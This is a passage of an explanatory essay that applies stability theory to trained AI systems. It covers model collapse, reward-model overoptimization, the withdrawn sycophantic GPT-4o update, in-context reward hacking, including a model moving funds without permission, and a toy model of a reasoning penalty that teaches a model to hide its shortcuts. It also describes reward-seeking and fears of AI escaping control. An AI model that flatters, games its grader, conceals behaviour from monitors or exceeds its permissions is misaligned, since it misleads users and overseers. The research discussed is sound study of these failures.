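To see why, suppose the current weights are a distance d from the stable ones. The data then differ from the stable data by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the curvature is at least γ, the best weights for these data are at most βεd/γ from the stable ones. Each round therefore multiplies the distance by at most βε/γ, which is below 1 when the condition holds.

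This is a stability condition in Maxwell's sense, since it uses a system's constants to show that disturbances die away. It also covers large disturbances, but it is less exact than Maxwell's condition, which separates stable machines from unstable ones. A system that fails this test may still settle. However, Perdomo and colleagues showed that dropping any one assumption allows cases that never settle. If the loss is a straight line, with no curvature, retraining can jump between the two ends of the allowed range forever, however small ε is.

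### The simplest case

Suppose a forecaster predicts one number, θ, and sets each new forecast to the average outcome of the previous round. That average is m + eθ, where θ is the forecast used in that round and m and e are constants. The stable forecast is m/(1 − e), and each round multiplies the distance from it by e. This is the once-a-second correction rule with a gain of k = 1 − e.

| e | Distance from the stable forecast, round by round | Behaviour |
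|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63 | smooth return |
| −0.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25, 0.63 | shrinking oscillation |
| −1.2 | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3, 20.7 | growing oscillation |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 | steady growth |

The forecast settles when e is between −1 and 1. The theorem gives the same limits, because β and γ are both 1 for a loss of half the squared error, and ε is the size of e.

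A value of −1.2 could describe a short cut on which each extra minute in the forecast deters enough drivers to make the journey 1.2 minutes shorter. If m is 44 minutes, the stable forecast is 20 minutes. A forecast of 21 minutes leads to journeys of 18.8 minutes, and the following rounds give 21.4, 18.3 and 22.1. The swings must eventually stop growing, since no journey can be quicker than on an empty road.

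The theorem treats e = −1.2 and e = 1.2 alike, but they need different remedies. If the forecaster moves only halfway towards the latest average each time, the factor becomes (1 + e)/2. This is −0.1 for e = −1.2, so the hunting almost disappears after one round, but it is 1.1 for e = 1.2, so the forecast still diverges. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) similarly proves that, in a one-number example where the outcome rises with the forecast, retraining in small steps diverges above the limit whatever the step size.

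Keeping old data also lowers the gain. If each forecast is the average outcome of all the rounds so far, the errors for e = −1.2 are 10, −12, 1.2, 0.32 and 0.14.

Sometimes no stable forecast exists. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below a half and 0 otherwise, so full retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. No finite ε describes this population, because a tiny change in the forecast can reverse the outcome. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice, because they arise whenever someone acts on a cut-off, as when a lender refuses everyone above a certain predicted risk.

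A stable model can also perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which ε is between half the limit and the limit. Consistent with the theorem, retraining converges, but to the model whose loss is highest once people have reacted to it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable and best models are close together when ε is small enough relative to γ and the loss does not change too steeply with the data.

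### Fitting a bell curve to its own samples

A generative model, which produces text or images, can supply its successor's training data directly. The simplest example is a bell curve, which has only a mean and a variance (a measure of its spread). At each step, one draws n numbers from the current curve and fits the next curve to them.

Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, measures the spread around the sample's own mean. The numbers lie slightly closer to that mean than to the true one, so the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round. With n = 100, an average of about 37% of the original variance is left after 100 rounds. In a typical run only about 13% is left, because a few runs with large variances raise the average.

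Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. The average variance over many runs stays constant only because a few runs have ever larger variances while the rest shrink. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the spread of a bell curve disappears after roughly n rounds. For a model of word frequencies, the time it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text, so rare words disappear first.

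Each round adds a small random error to the mean, and nothing pulls the mean back towards its original value. In the correction rule, this is a gain of zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in Shumailov and colleagues' theorem this wandering, not the loss of variance, makes the total error grow without limit.

New real data reduce errors that would otherwise go uncorrected. If a tenth of each round's 100 numbers come from the original curve, a tenth of any error in the mean disappears each round. The mean then typically stays within about 0.22 standard deviations of the true mean, and the expected variance settles at about 95% of its true value.

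### Experiments with language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested the same loop on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights. They first trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then predicted the 64 tokens (words or parts of words) that would follow each 64-token block of the articles, producing an artificial collection of the same size. The next model trained on that collection, and this continued for nine generations.

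Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model trained on real articles had a perplexity of 34. In later models trained without any of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, it rose only slightly. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a passage on architecture, and the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

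Researchers disagree about whether to call this "collapse". Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, loss of variance and loss of rare material. They note that in the 2023 version of the language-model experiment, the error rose, fell somewhat and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Because the error levelled off, this deterioration is not instability in Maxwell's sense.

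### Mixing in real data

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, derived a stability condition for models that train on a fixed set of real data plus their own latest output. Let λ be the number of synthetic examples for each real one. Let d be the distance between the real data and the output of the best model of the chosen type, α the curvature of the loss at that model, and L the rate at which the curvature can change from one example to another. With unlimited samples, retraining is stable if

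λ(1 + Ld/α) < 1/2.

If the best model is perfect, d is zero and the condition allows up to one synthetic example for every two real ones. A less accurate type of model needs a larger share of real data.

Bertrand and colleagues' result is the closest to Maxwell's method of any on retraining. They linearised one round of retraining about the best model and found a condition under which every small departure from it shrinks. Like Maxwell's condition, it applies only near the steady state, but unlike his it is sufficient without being known to be necessary, and it can be much stricter than it needs to be. When a model estimates the mean of a bell curve, for example, one round multiplies the error by λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of synthetic examples for each real one. This factor is below 1 for any finite λ, so the mean returns to its proper value even when λ is 10, though the error then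 shrinks by only 9% a round.

Their experiments with image generators are consistent with this. A modern generator trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs remained stable at every ratio they tried, up to one synthetic image per real image. The same type of generator trained on faces was stable only when λ was below 0.5. Every model that trained only on its own output got steadily worse.

### Keeping the old data

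In most of the early experiments, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that data on the internet accumulate instead. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the earlier ones, but it stayed level or fell when the team added the new stories to all the old ones.

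In a further test, the team replaced the data each time with a purely synthetic collection as large as the accumulated one. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger collection was not the main reason accumulation helped. Accumulation worked less well for a simple type of image generator trained on faces. The generator's error kept rising slowly, and it stopped producing details such as glasses.

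They explained the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data. Let c be the error of the first model, which comes from random noise in the real data. If new data replace old, each round adds fresh noise of the same size, and the error after n rounds is cn. If data accumulate, the batch from round i is only a fraction 1/i of the collection when it arrives. Its noise adds c/i² to the squared error, and the total is

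c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds cπ²/6, or about 1.64c. After 100 rounds, the error is 100c with replacement and 1.63c with accumulation.

Under this result, the error stays within a limit but never dies away, so this is not stability in Maxwell's sense. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the related criticism that the final model is still worse than one trained only on real data.

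### The dispute by 2026

Most researchers now debate the conditions for collapse rather than whether it is inevitable. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), collapse depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data and the growth of the training set. The paper adds that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and that a biased choice of examples can speed up collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several papers in which larger models and larger data sets made collapse worse.

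Results for diffusion models, a common type of image generator, also vary. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model stayed close to the real data when 90% of the training data in each round was new and real. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cites experiments in which a small share of synthetic data seriously harmed models and others in which synthetic data helped.

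Earlier analyses that added new real data each round either discarded the old data or assumed that developers could tell real data from synthetic, which is often impossible with material from the web. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) drops both restrictions for models that fit a bell curve. Each round adds a batch of mixed real and synthetic numbers to the existing collection, and the next curve is fitted to the whole collection without distinguishing real numbers from synthetic ones. The fitted curve returns to the true one if and only if a particular sum grows without limit. Each round's term in the sum is the real share of the new batch multiplied by the batch's share of the collection.

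Suppose every batch has the same size, so the batch in round t makes up about 1/t of the collection. If a tenth of each batch is real, the product of these two shares is about 0.1/t. The sum of these products over all rounds grows without limit, so the curve recovers. If the real share falls as 1/t, the products fall as 1/t², so their sum is finite and some error remains. With no new real data, the sum is zero. The average squared error in the mean then stays below twice its original value but does not disappear, much as in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression.

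This condition is both necessary and sufficient, so it separates the schedules of new data that work from those that fail. In that respect, it is closer to Maxwell's condition than Bertrand and colleagues' is. But recovery can be extremely slow. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, halving the typical error in the mean takes about four times as many rounds. If 90% is synthetic, it takes about 1,000 times as many, too many for a developer who retrains a model once a year to ever see the benefit.

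### What researchers have measured

Nobody seems to have measured all the constants in any of these conditions for a deployed system. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no research that put a series of models into real use and recorded how the data changed after each one. They explain that the results of such an experiment would cover only the models tried, and that it could be expensive or unethical. It could also take years, because loan applicants learn only gradually how a new model scores them. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theorem on real credit records, but they simulated the applicants' reactions with a formula.

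The loss function's constants are also a problem, because a neural network's loss is generally not bowl-shaped in its weights and there may be no positive γ to measure. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version of the theorem that places its requirement on the model's predictions instead of its weights. Neural networks can meet this requirement more easily.

Researchers have measured single links in the loop. *Performative Power* (2022) uses a study of search advertising in which moving an advertisement from the second position to the first raised its clicks by 0.0048 per appearance, a 21% increase over the second position's usual rate. A search company therefore influences the clicks it may later use as training data. But this figure does not show how far the clicks would move after a given change in the model's weights, which is needed to determine ε, or whether retraining would settle.

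*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) suggests counting the drivers who change their route because of a forecast. This would measure how many people respond, but not how much their response changes the traffic. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites research showing that feedback loops can arise unnoticed and increase false alarms, and proposes a test to detect them before a model goes into use. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) offers practitioners only a conceptual chart for judging how strong the effect is and how much harm it could do.

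For generative models, the most important unknown is the share of synthetic material in the training data. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that the experiments on collapse provide no way to judge a dataset of unknown origin. There is strong laboratory evidence that models collapse when they train only on their predecessors' output, but developers of large models do not normally train them that way. Meta trained the first version of Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues presume that these growing datasets included both human and machine-made text.

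Turgeman and Tirer note that generative models have continued to improve dramatically. This counts against the most severe predictions, but better methods and more computing power could hide some damage from synthetic data. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the loss of rare material a more realistic danger than general collapse. A model can get worse at unusual cases while its average error stays level, so developers need to test those cases separately.

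## Language models trained on reward and approval

A feedback loop can be stable and still settle at the wrong value. This matters for language models because developers train them on measures of quality, such as automatic scores and user ratings, which can be wrong. An engine with a faulty speed gauge can run steadily at the wrong speed, whereas a hunting engine's speed keeps swinging above and below the target.

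### A governor with a false gauge

Suppose a regulator should hold an engine at 36 revolutions a minute, but its gauge reads 10% low, showing 0.9s at a true speed of s. The gauge then shows 36 when the engine is running at 40. If the regulator subtracts a fraction k of the apparent error from the speed each second, the next speed is s − k(0.9s − 36). Each correction multiplies the distance from 40 by 1 − 0.9k. With k = 1, an engine that starts at the correct speed of 36 goes to 39.6, then 39.96, and settles at 40.

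The loop is stable for any k between 0 and about 2.2, a slightly wider range than with an accurate gauge. Routh's test would not reveal the fault, because it only determines whether departures from the resting speed die away. Raising k from 0.5 to 1 just brings the engine to the wrong speed sooner. A Watt governor's lasting error shows on the gauge, but here the gauge reads exactly 36, so the operator needs a second measurement to find the fault, such as counting the turns against a watch.

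### Optimising a learned reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the language model produces. Asking people for all these scores would be slow and expensive, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model acts as the gauge in this feedback loop, and its error can grow during training because the language model starts to produce answers unlike those people originally judged.

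Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed far more judgements than people could supply, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on examples the gold model had labelled, then optimised answers against a proxy and checked them with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern they called overoptimization.

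Their measure of distance, d, is the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − β log d).

They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, without changing any weights. The curve was then

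R = d(α − βd).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it.

The formulas show how far optimization can go past the best point before it does real harm. In reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. For best-of-n, it returns at twice the peak distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, reinforcement learning gives its largest gain, 1.36, at a distance of 2.7. The gain is gone by 7.4, and beyond that the answers are worse than the original model's.

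All of this can happen in a stable loop. Developers often subtract a penalty for distance d, such as λd², from the proxy score. If the proxy score rises by 1.5 for each unit of d, training settles at d = 0.75/λ. With λ = 0.28, it settles close to the point where the gold score is highest. With λ = 0.1, it settles at d = 7.5, where the gold score is slightly below its starting value. Both points are stable, so developers can tell which is better only from the gold score, which they do not have outside an experiment.

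*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It used another language model, GPT-4, to judge the answers. The logarithmic curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well as the logarithmic curve, so the evidence is better for a peak than for a particular formula. Correcting for the length of the answers did not eliminate the decline and may have made it worse.

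*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no clear law for how the amount of preference data changes the curve. A developer would need such a law to calculate how much more data would move the peak to a given distance.

Changing what the reward measures can help more than changing how strongly the model is optimized for it. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model, the auditor, to question other models and discover behaviours the researchers had planted in them. Their first two rewards scored each investigation on its own, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

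They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, a method that was harder to exploit. They also had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms low. When these models made up half the training, the auditor scored 72.7 for the quality of its investigations, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

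The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made the flattery worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a copy of the company's first announcement, also lists too much focus on short-term feedback as a cause.

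The example steam engine in the discussion of Vyshnegradskii's rules also failed after a combination of individually safe changes, but it failed by hunting. A simple model shows how combined rewards can cause trouble without any loss of stability. Let a measure how flattering the model is. Suppose that the main reward is highest at a = 0 and pulls towards it with strength p, while the ratings are highest at a = 1 and pull with strength q. Training then follows

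da/dt = −pa + q(1 − a),

which comes to rest at a = q/(p + q). The root of its characteristic equation is −(p + q).

| Main reward p | User ratings q | Resting value of a | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | −5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 |

Adding the approval ratings makes the training loop settle faster, but on a more flattering model. Weakening the main reward makes the final model even more flattering, though the loop remains stable.

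OpenAI's checks before the release were not independent enough to catch this. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. That trial relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It has since said it will add such a test and let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when the metrics look good.

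Repeated training on ratings could become unstable if flattery changed what users want. Suppose each unit of flattery raises users' preferred level by c, so ratings are highest at 1 + ca. The root becomes −(p + q − qc). If p and q are both 1, flattery grows without limit when c exceeds 2. The GPT-4o episode is good evidence of a wrong target, but it involved one update that lasted a few days, so it provides no estimate of c and no evidence of a runaway loop.

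### Conversations that reinforce themselves

A conversation can also form a feedback loop, without any change to the model's weights. Someone suggests a doubtful idea, the chatbot agrees, and the person returns with a stronger version and more confidence in it. Let u be the distance between the person's belief and what the evidence supports. Suppose friends, facts and second thoughts remove a fifth of u between exchanges, while the chatbot's reply adds 0.3gu, where g is how fully it echoes the person. Each exchange then multiplies u by 0.8 + 0.3g.

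If g is 0.5, the factor is 0.95 and the belief slowly returns to normal. If g is 1, the factor is 1.1, and after ten exchanges u is about 2.6 times as large. This would be an instability in Maxwell's sense, with u growing continually, without swinging, until the person reached complete certainty. Lowering g or strengthening the outside influences would correct it.

Some evidence supports the links in this loop. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, flattering answers about a personal conflict left people more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. Participants also rated those answers as better, so training on ratings would tend to raise g.

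Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated the feedback loop between a chatbot and its user. The simulated users updated their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, yet could still become confident in false ideas. The effect persisted when the chatbot could not invent facts and when users knew that it might be flattering them. The simulation does not show how often real conversations spiral this way. To find out, researchers would have to measure how people's beliefs change from one exchange to the next, with and without an agreeable chatbot. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made flattery worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

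A model can form a feedback loop when the results of its actions affect what it does next. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, had a model write social media posts and revise them to attract more engagement. Over successive rounds, the posts became more engaging but also more toxic. In other tests, a model had to complete tasks with simulated tools that returned errors. For example, a model that lacks the money to pay a bill may move funds from another account without permission.

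The loop that produces the posts is doing what its objective requires, and that objective leaves out toxicity, so the growing toxicity is not an instability, though it could look like one. The payment loop even settles once the bill is paid. Adding the missing constraint to the objective would address the cause of the harm, while lowering the gain would only slow it. Tests of the model's training would not reveal either loop, because the weights stay fixed while the loops run.

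*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a more extreme arrangement, in which the model supplied its own reward. A small chat model answered 2,400 questions, mostly about itself, and marked each answer from 0 to 9. Training then made the answers with high marks more likely. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same questions in the same order, but the resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed human feelings, one wrote strings of hyphenated words, and one praised its own answer as worth full marks.

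Here training changes the measure of the model's behavior along with the model, so nothing fixed pulls the model back. The runs may have separated because small differences grew, as in an unstable governor, or because differences accumulated, like the errors in the mean of a bell curve refitted to its own samples. Measuring how fast pairs of runs separate from nearly identical starting points would help distinguish these explanations. Zhong presents the work as a toy project and did not test most of its design choices.

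### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers another way to measure what the model is doing. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts but can detect them only when the model mentions them in this reasoning.

The model then has two ways to improve its score. It can take fewer shortcuts, or it can mention fewer of them. Let s be the share of tasks on which it takes a shortcut and p the share of those shortcuts that it mentions. Suppose each shortcut earns 1 point and each mention costs 2, so that the average score is s − 2sp. Training that climbs this score follows

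ds/dt = 1 − 2p and dp/dt = −2s.

Mentioning fewer shortcuts always pays. Taking more of them pays as soon as p is below a half.

If the model initially mentions 90% of its shortcuts and takes them on 30% of tasks, it stops taking them before it learns to hide them. If it instead starts by taking them on 50% of tasks, that share first falls to 30%, but by then the model mentions only half of its shortcuts (p = 0.5). The share then rises again and passes 58% as the last mention disappears. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see them fall from 45% of tasks to 15% and then to zero, and would think the penalty had worked.

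The equations are much simpler than real training, but they show why a penalty on the measurement is worse than a gauge that always reads 10% low. An engineer can correct for a constant error after measuring it once. With the penalty, the loop rewards the error, so the error grows, and the state in which the model hides every shortcut is stable.

### Testing what a model aims for

If a stability test cannot detect a wrong target, researchers need another way to find out what a trained model is aiming for. One approach is to change what the model believes about its gauge, the grader that scores its answers, and see whether its behaviour changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to measure reward-seeking, which it defines as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. In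 one example, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of text indicated that the grader rewarded even ones.

A model may distrust such a hint in a conversation, so the team changed its beliefs through further training. They wrote articles, papers and textbook pages as though a chosen fact were true, and trained two copies of the model on opposite versions. In the first version, the grader preferred one style of code and the developer preferred another. The second version swapped them. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies used the first style. If the copy trained on the first version uses it 70% of the time and the other copy 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour.

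The contrast between grader and developer matters. If the documents contained only one preference, the model might adopt the grader's style because it assumed users wanted it too.

The team applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. Beliefs about the grader also had a much larger effect on the late version's honesty. In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise not to use a certain tool.

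The researchers tested the method on models whose aims they already knew. One was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. On one style choice, its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers also trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified each model's target.

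The result may not apply to every kind of reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) ran a similar test on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this does not show which difference matters. The gap that grew during one run shows that late o3 versions followed the gauge more closely than early ones, even where the developers wanted something else, but it may level off and so is not evidence of an instability.

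### How traits spread during training

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues try to explain why such traits become more common. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they report confirming it across several kinds of reinforcement learning and several models.

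*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same question with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. The equation divides this change into selection, which depends on how closely the trait is associated with success, and transmission, which covers changes in the trait as it is passed on. In training, the model's possible answers take the place of the population, and reward takes the place of success. A trait can therefore spread without earning any reward, if it tends to occur in answers that do.

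The selection part is easy to calculate for a trait that an answer either has or lacks. Let p now be the share of answers with the trait, D the amount by which their average reward exceeds that of the rest, and η the learning rate. If training acts on the answers directly and D stays constant, then

dp/dt = ηp(1 − p)D.

With ηD at 0.01 per step, a trait present in 1% of answers reaches 50% after about 460 steps.

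This equation has two resting points, p = 0 and p = 1. Linearising it gives a root of ηD at p = 0 and −ηD at p = 1. If the trait is flattery and flattering answers score slightly higher, never flattering is an unstable resting point and always flattering is a stable one. The same training run can therefore be described as instability at the intended behaviour or as stability at the wrong one. Both result from the sign of D, which the reward determines, so a lower learning rate delays the change but cannot reverse it.

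Researchers tested the Price equation on a model's internal features, which are patterns of activity inside the network, while the model trained on school mathematics problems. In one test, they kept each answer's trait score fixed for 20 steps, so that only selection could change the average. They also followed three features that were positively, negatively or hardly correlated with reward at the start. A feature's initial correlation was associated with the direction of its change, but the size and course of the change varied. The features levelled off early, while the model's mathematics continued to improve. An engineer could not safely use the initial correlation alone to predict a long training run.

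More varied training may also make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. *Physics of RL* supports this hypothesis with a mathematical toy model. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 steps. If there is only one type of task, a habit specific to that task and a general strategy of pleasing the grader can both gain from every step. With 100 types of task, each specific habit gains from only ten steps, while the general strategy still gains from all 1,000. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, even when it is very rare at the start.

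Selection can spread good traits in the same way. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial behaviour in realistic situations and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the training areas. The improvements persisted when testers tried to undermine them. However, Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model can also score well on such benchmarks. Measuring the grader gap before and after this training would help show whether the model had acquired the traits or had become better at recognising what its graders reward.

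## The arguments over a stability theory for trained AI

The case for a stability theory of AI like Maxwell's theory of governors depends on four premises: feedback loops cause some serious AI failures, trial and error will not remove those failures in time, a few measurable quantities can describe them, and developers would use the theory. Most writers on the subject argue about only one or two of these premises, and some want much more from control theory than a test of stability.

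### Feedback loops and serious failures

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier mainly objects that most evidence of safety comes from testing particular models under particular conditions, with no proof that covers other conditions. The paper also lists badly specified rewards, failures on unfamiliar inputs, a shortage of human oversight, poor understanding of what happens inside a model, and deception. A stability test would help with few of these problems, because a model can exploit a flawed reward or deceive its users steadily, just as an engine with an inaccurate gauge can run steadily at the wrong speed.

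*Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) discusses recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself or builds its successor. Errors might grow in such a loop. The essay compares aligning the system only at the start to firing a rocket at Mars with no means of steering. Spacecraft reach Mars because engineers keep measuring and correcting deviations from the planned course.

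Suppose a system's aims deviate from the intended ones, and each round of self-improvement makes the deviation 10% larger. After 50 rounds, the deviation is 117 times as large. If developers remove a fifth of the deviation before each round, it is multiplied by 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 per round, and less than 0.2% of it is left after 50 rounds.

According to the essay, delay can ruin such a scheme. In this example, if each correction relies on a measurement six rounds old, the deviation swings back and forth by larger and larger amounts. The essay's remedy is to pause after every round until the tests are finished. A biased test is harder to deal with. If the measured deviation is always too high by b, the true deviation settles at about 1.8b below the target, however well the system started.

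In the discussion that followed *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, one reader objected that pessimists about AI fear the first system will already have the wrong goals and will cooperate only while it is too weak to pursue them. This fear does not assume that small errors grow, so a test for growing deviations would not detect the problem.

The first premise therefore holds for loss spikes and GAN failures, which researchers have traced to particular feedback loops. It is still a conjecture for the most serious failures that people fear.

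### Whether practice can wait for theory

In December 2017, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi told NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that the field had become alchemy (Synced, 2017). He meant that it relied on more and more tricks that worked but people barely understood. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a commentary on the dispute, also compares cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy.

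Facebook's Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the charge insulting and wrong. He replied that working devices have almost always come before their theory: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He compared Rahimi's complaint to "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot", the French engineer who helped to found thermodynamics. LeCun also thought the attitude dangerous because it had led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years. The networks worked, he argued, but nobody could prove that training would converge.

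Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that by rigour they meant better experiments more than new theorems. They wanted controlled tests that show why a method works. They also corrected one of the talk's examples of unstable training, which a software bug had caused. A change in rounding had turned Adam's β₂ from 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero.

The governor's history supports LeCun's account of the order of events, since Maxwell's paper came 80 years after Watt's first governor. It does not show that the wait was harmless, because some engineers bought governors that hunted perpetually. The aeroplane's history supports him less clearly. The Wright brothers had to throw out the published tables of aerodynamic data, but they built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements, which is close to what Rahimi and Recht asked for.

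Both sides had new evidence by 2026. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) admit that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and make little use of theory in their daily work. The great progress since 2017 therefore owes little to theory, as LeCun would have expected. A network's loss falls smoothly as its size, data and computing power increase, but nobody can fully explain this empirical law, the best-known regularity in the field.

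Rahimi's side can point to a theory that saves developers work. In an ordinary network, the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider, so developers must search for it again at each size. A theory of infinitely wide networks shows how to scale the settings with width so that the best learning rate hardly changes. Developers can then tune a small network and use the same learning rate for a large one. Simon and colleagues note that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well at ordinary widths.

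Trial and error also works only if people survive the errors. A steam engine that failed might kill its driver, but other engineers could improve the design. Some people who worry about AI argue that making a superhuman system safe could be no harder than inventing the steam engine and still end in disaster, because methods that worked on a weaker model might fail on one clever enough to pass its tests and escape its developers' control. Nobody would then get the chance to fix the fault, even if it needed only a little tinkering.

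This argument assumes that lessons from weaker models will not carry over to stronger ones, and that the first serious failure will be impossible to contain. Both claims are disputed. If both are true, they also make a theory harder to trust. Stodola could check his equations at a power plant, but nobody could safely test a theory of these stronger models by letting one fail. The second claim is weak for ordinary training failures. A loss spike wastes time and money, but developers have found several remedies by experiment.

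### What Maxwell's method needed

Maxwell could analyse Jenkin's governor because it met six conditions. The table compares the governor with a network in training and with the larger loop between a model, its developers and its users.

| Condition | Jenkin's governor | Network in training | Model, developers and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations | From mechanics | Written in the program | None for people's reactions |
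| Few variables | Three | Billions of weights, but some useful averages | Nobody knows which ones matter |
| Steady motion to return to | Constant speed | Rare, since the weights keep moving | Possible if retraining settles |
| Given set point | The chosen speed | Lowest loss | Disputed and hard to measure |
| Small disturbances | Slight changes of power or load | Sometimes, but not early in training | Often large or deliberate |
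| Parts that do not change | Yes, apart from friction | The curvature changes | Users and models both change |

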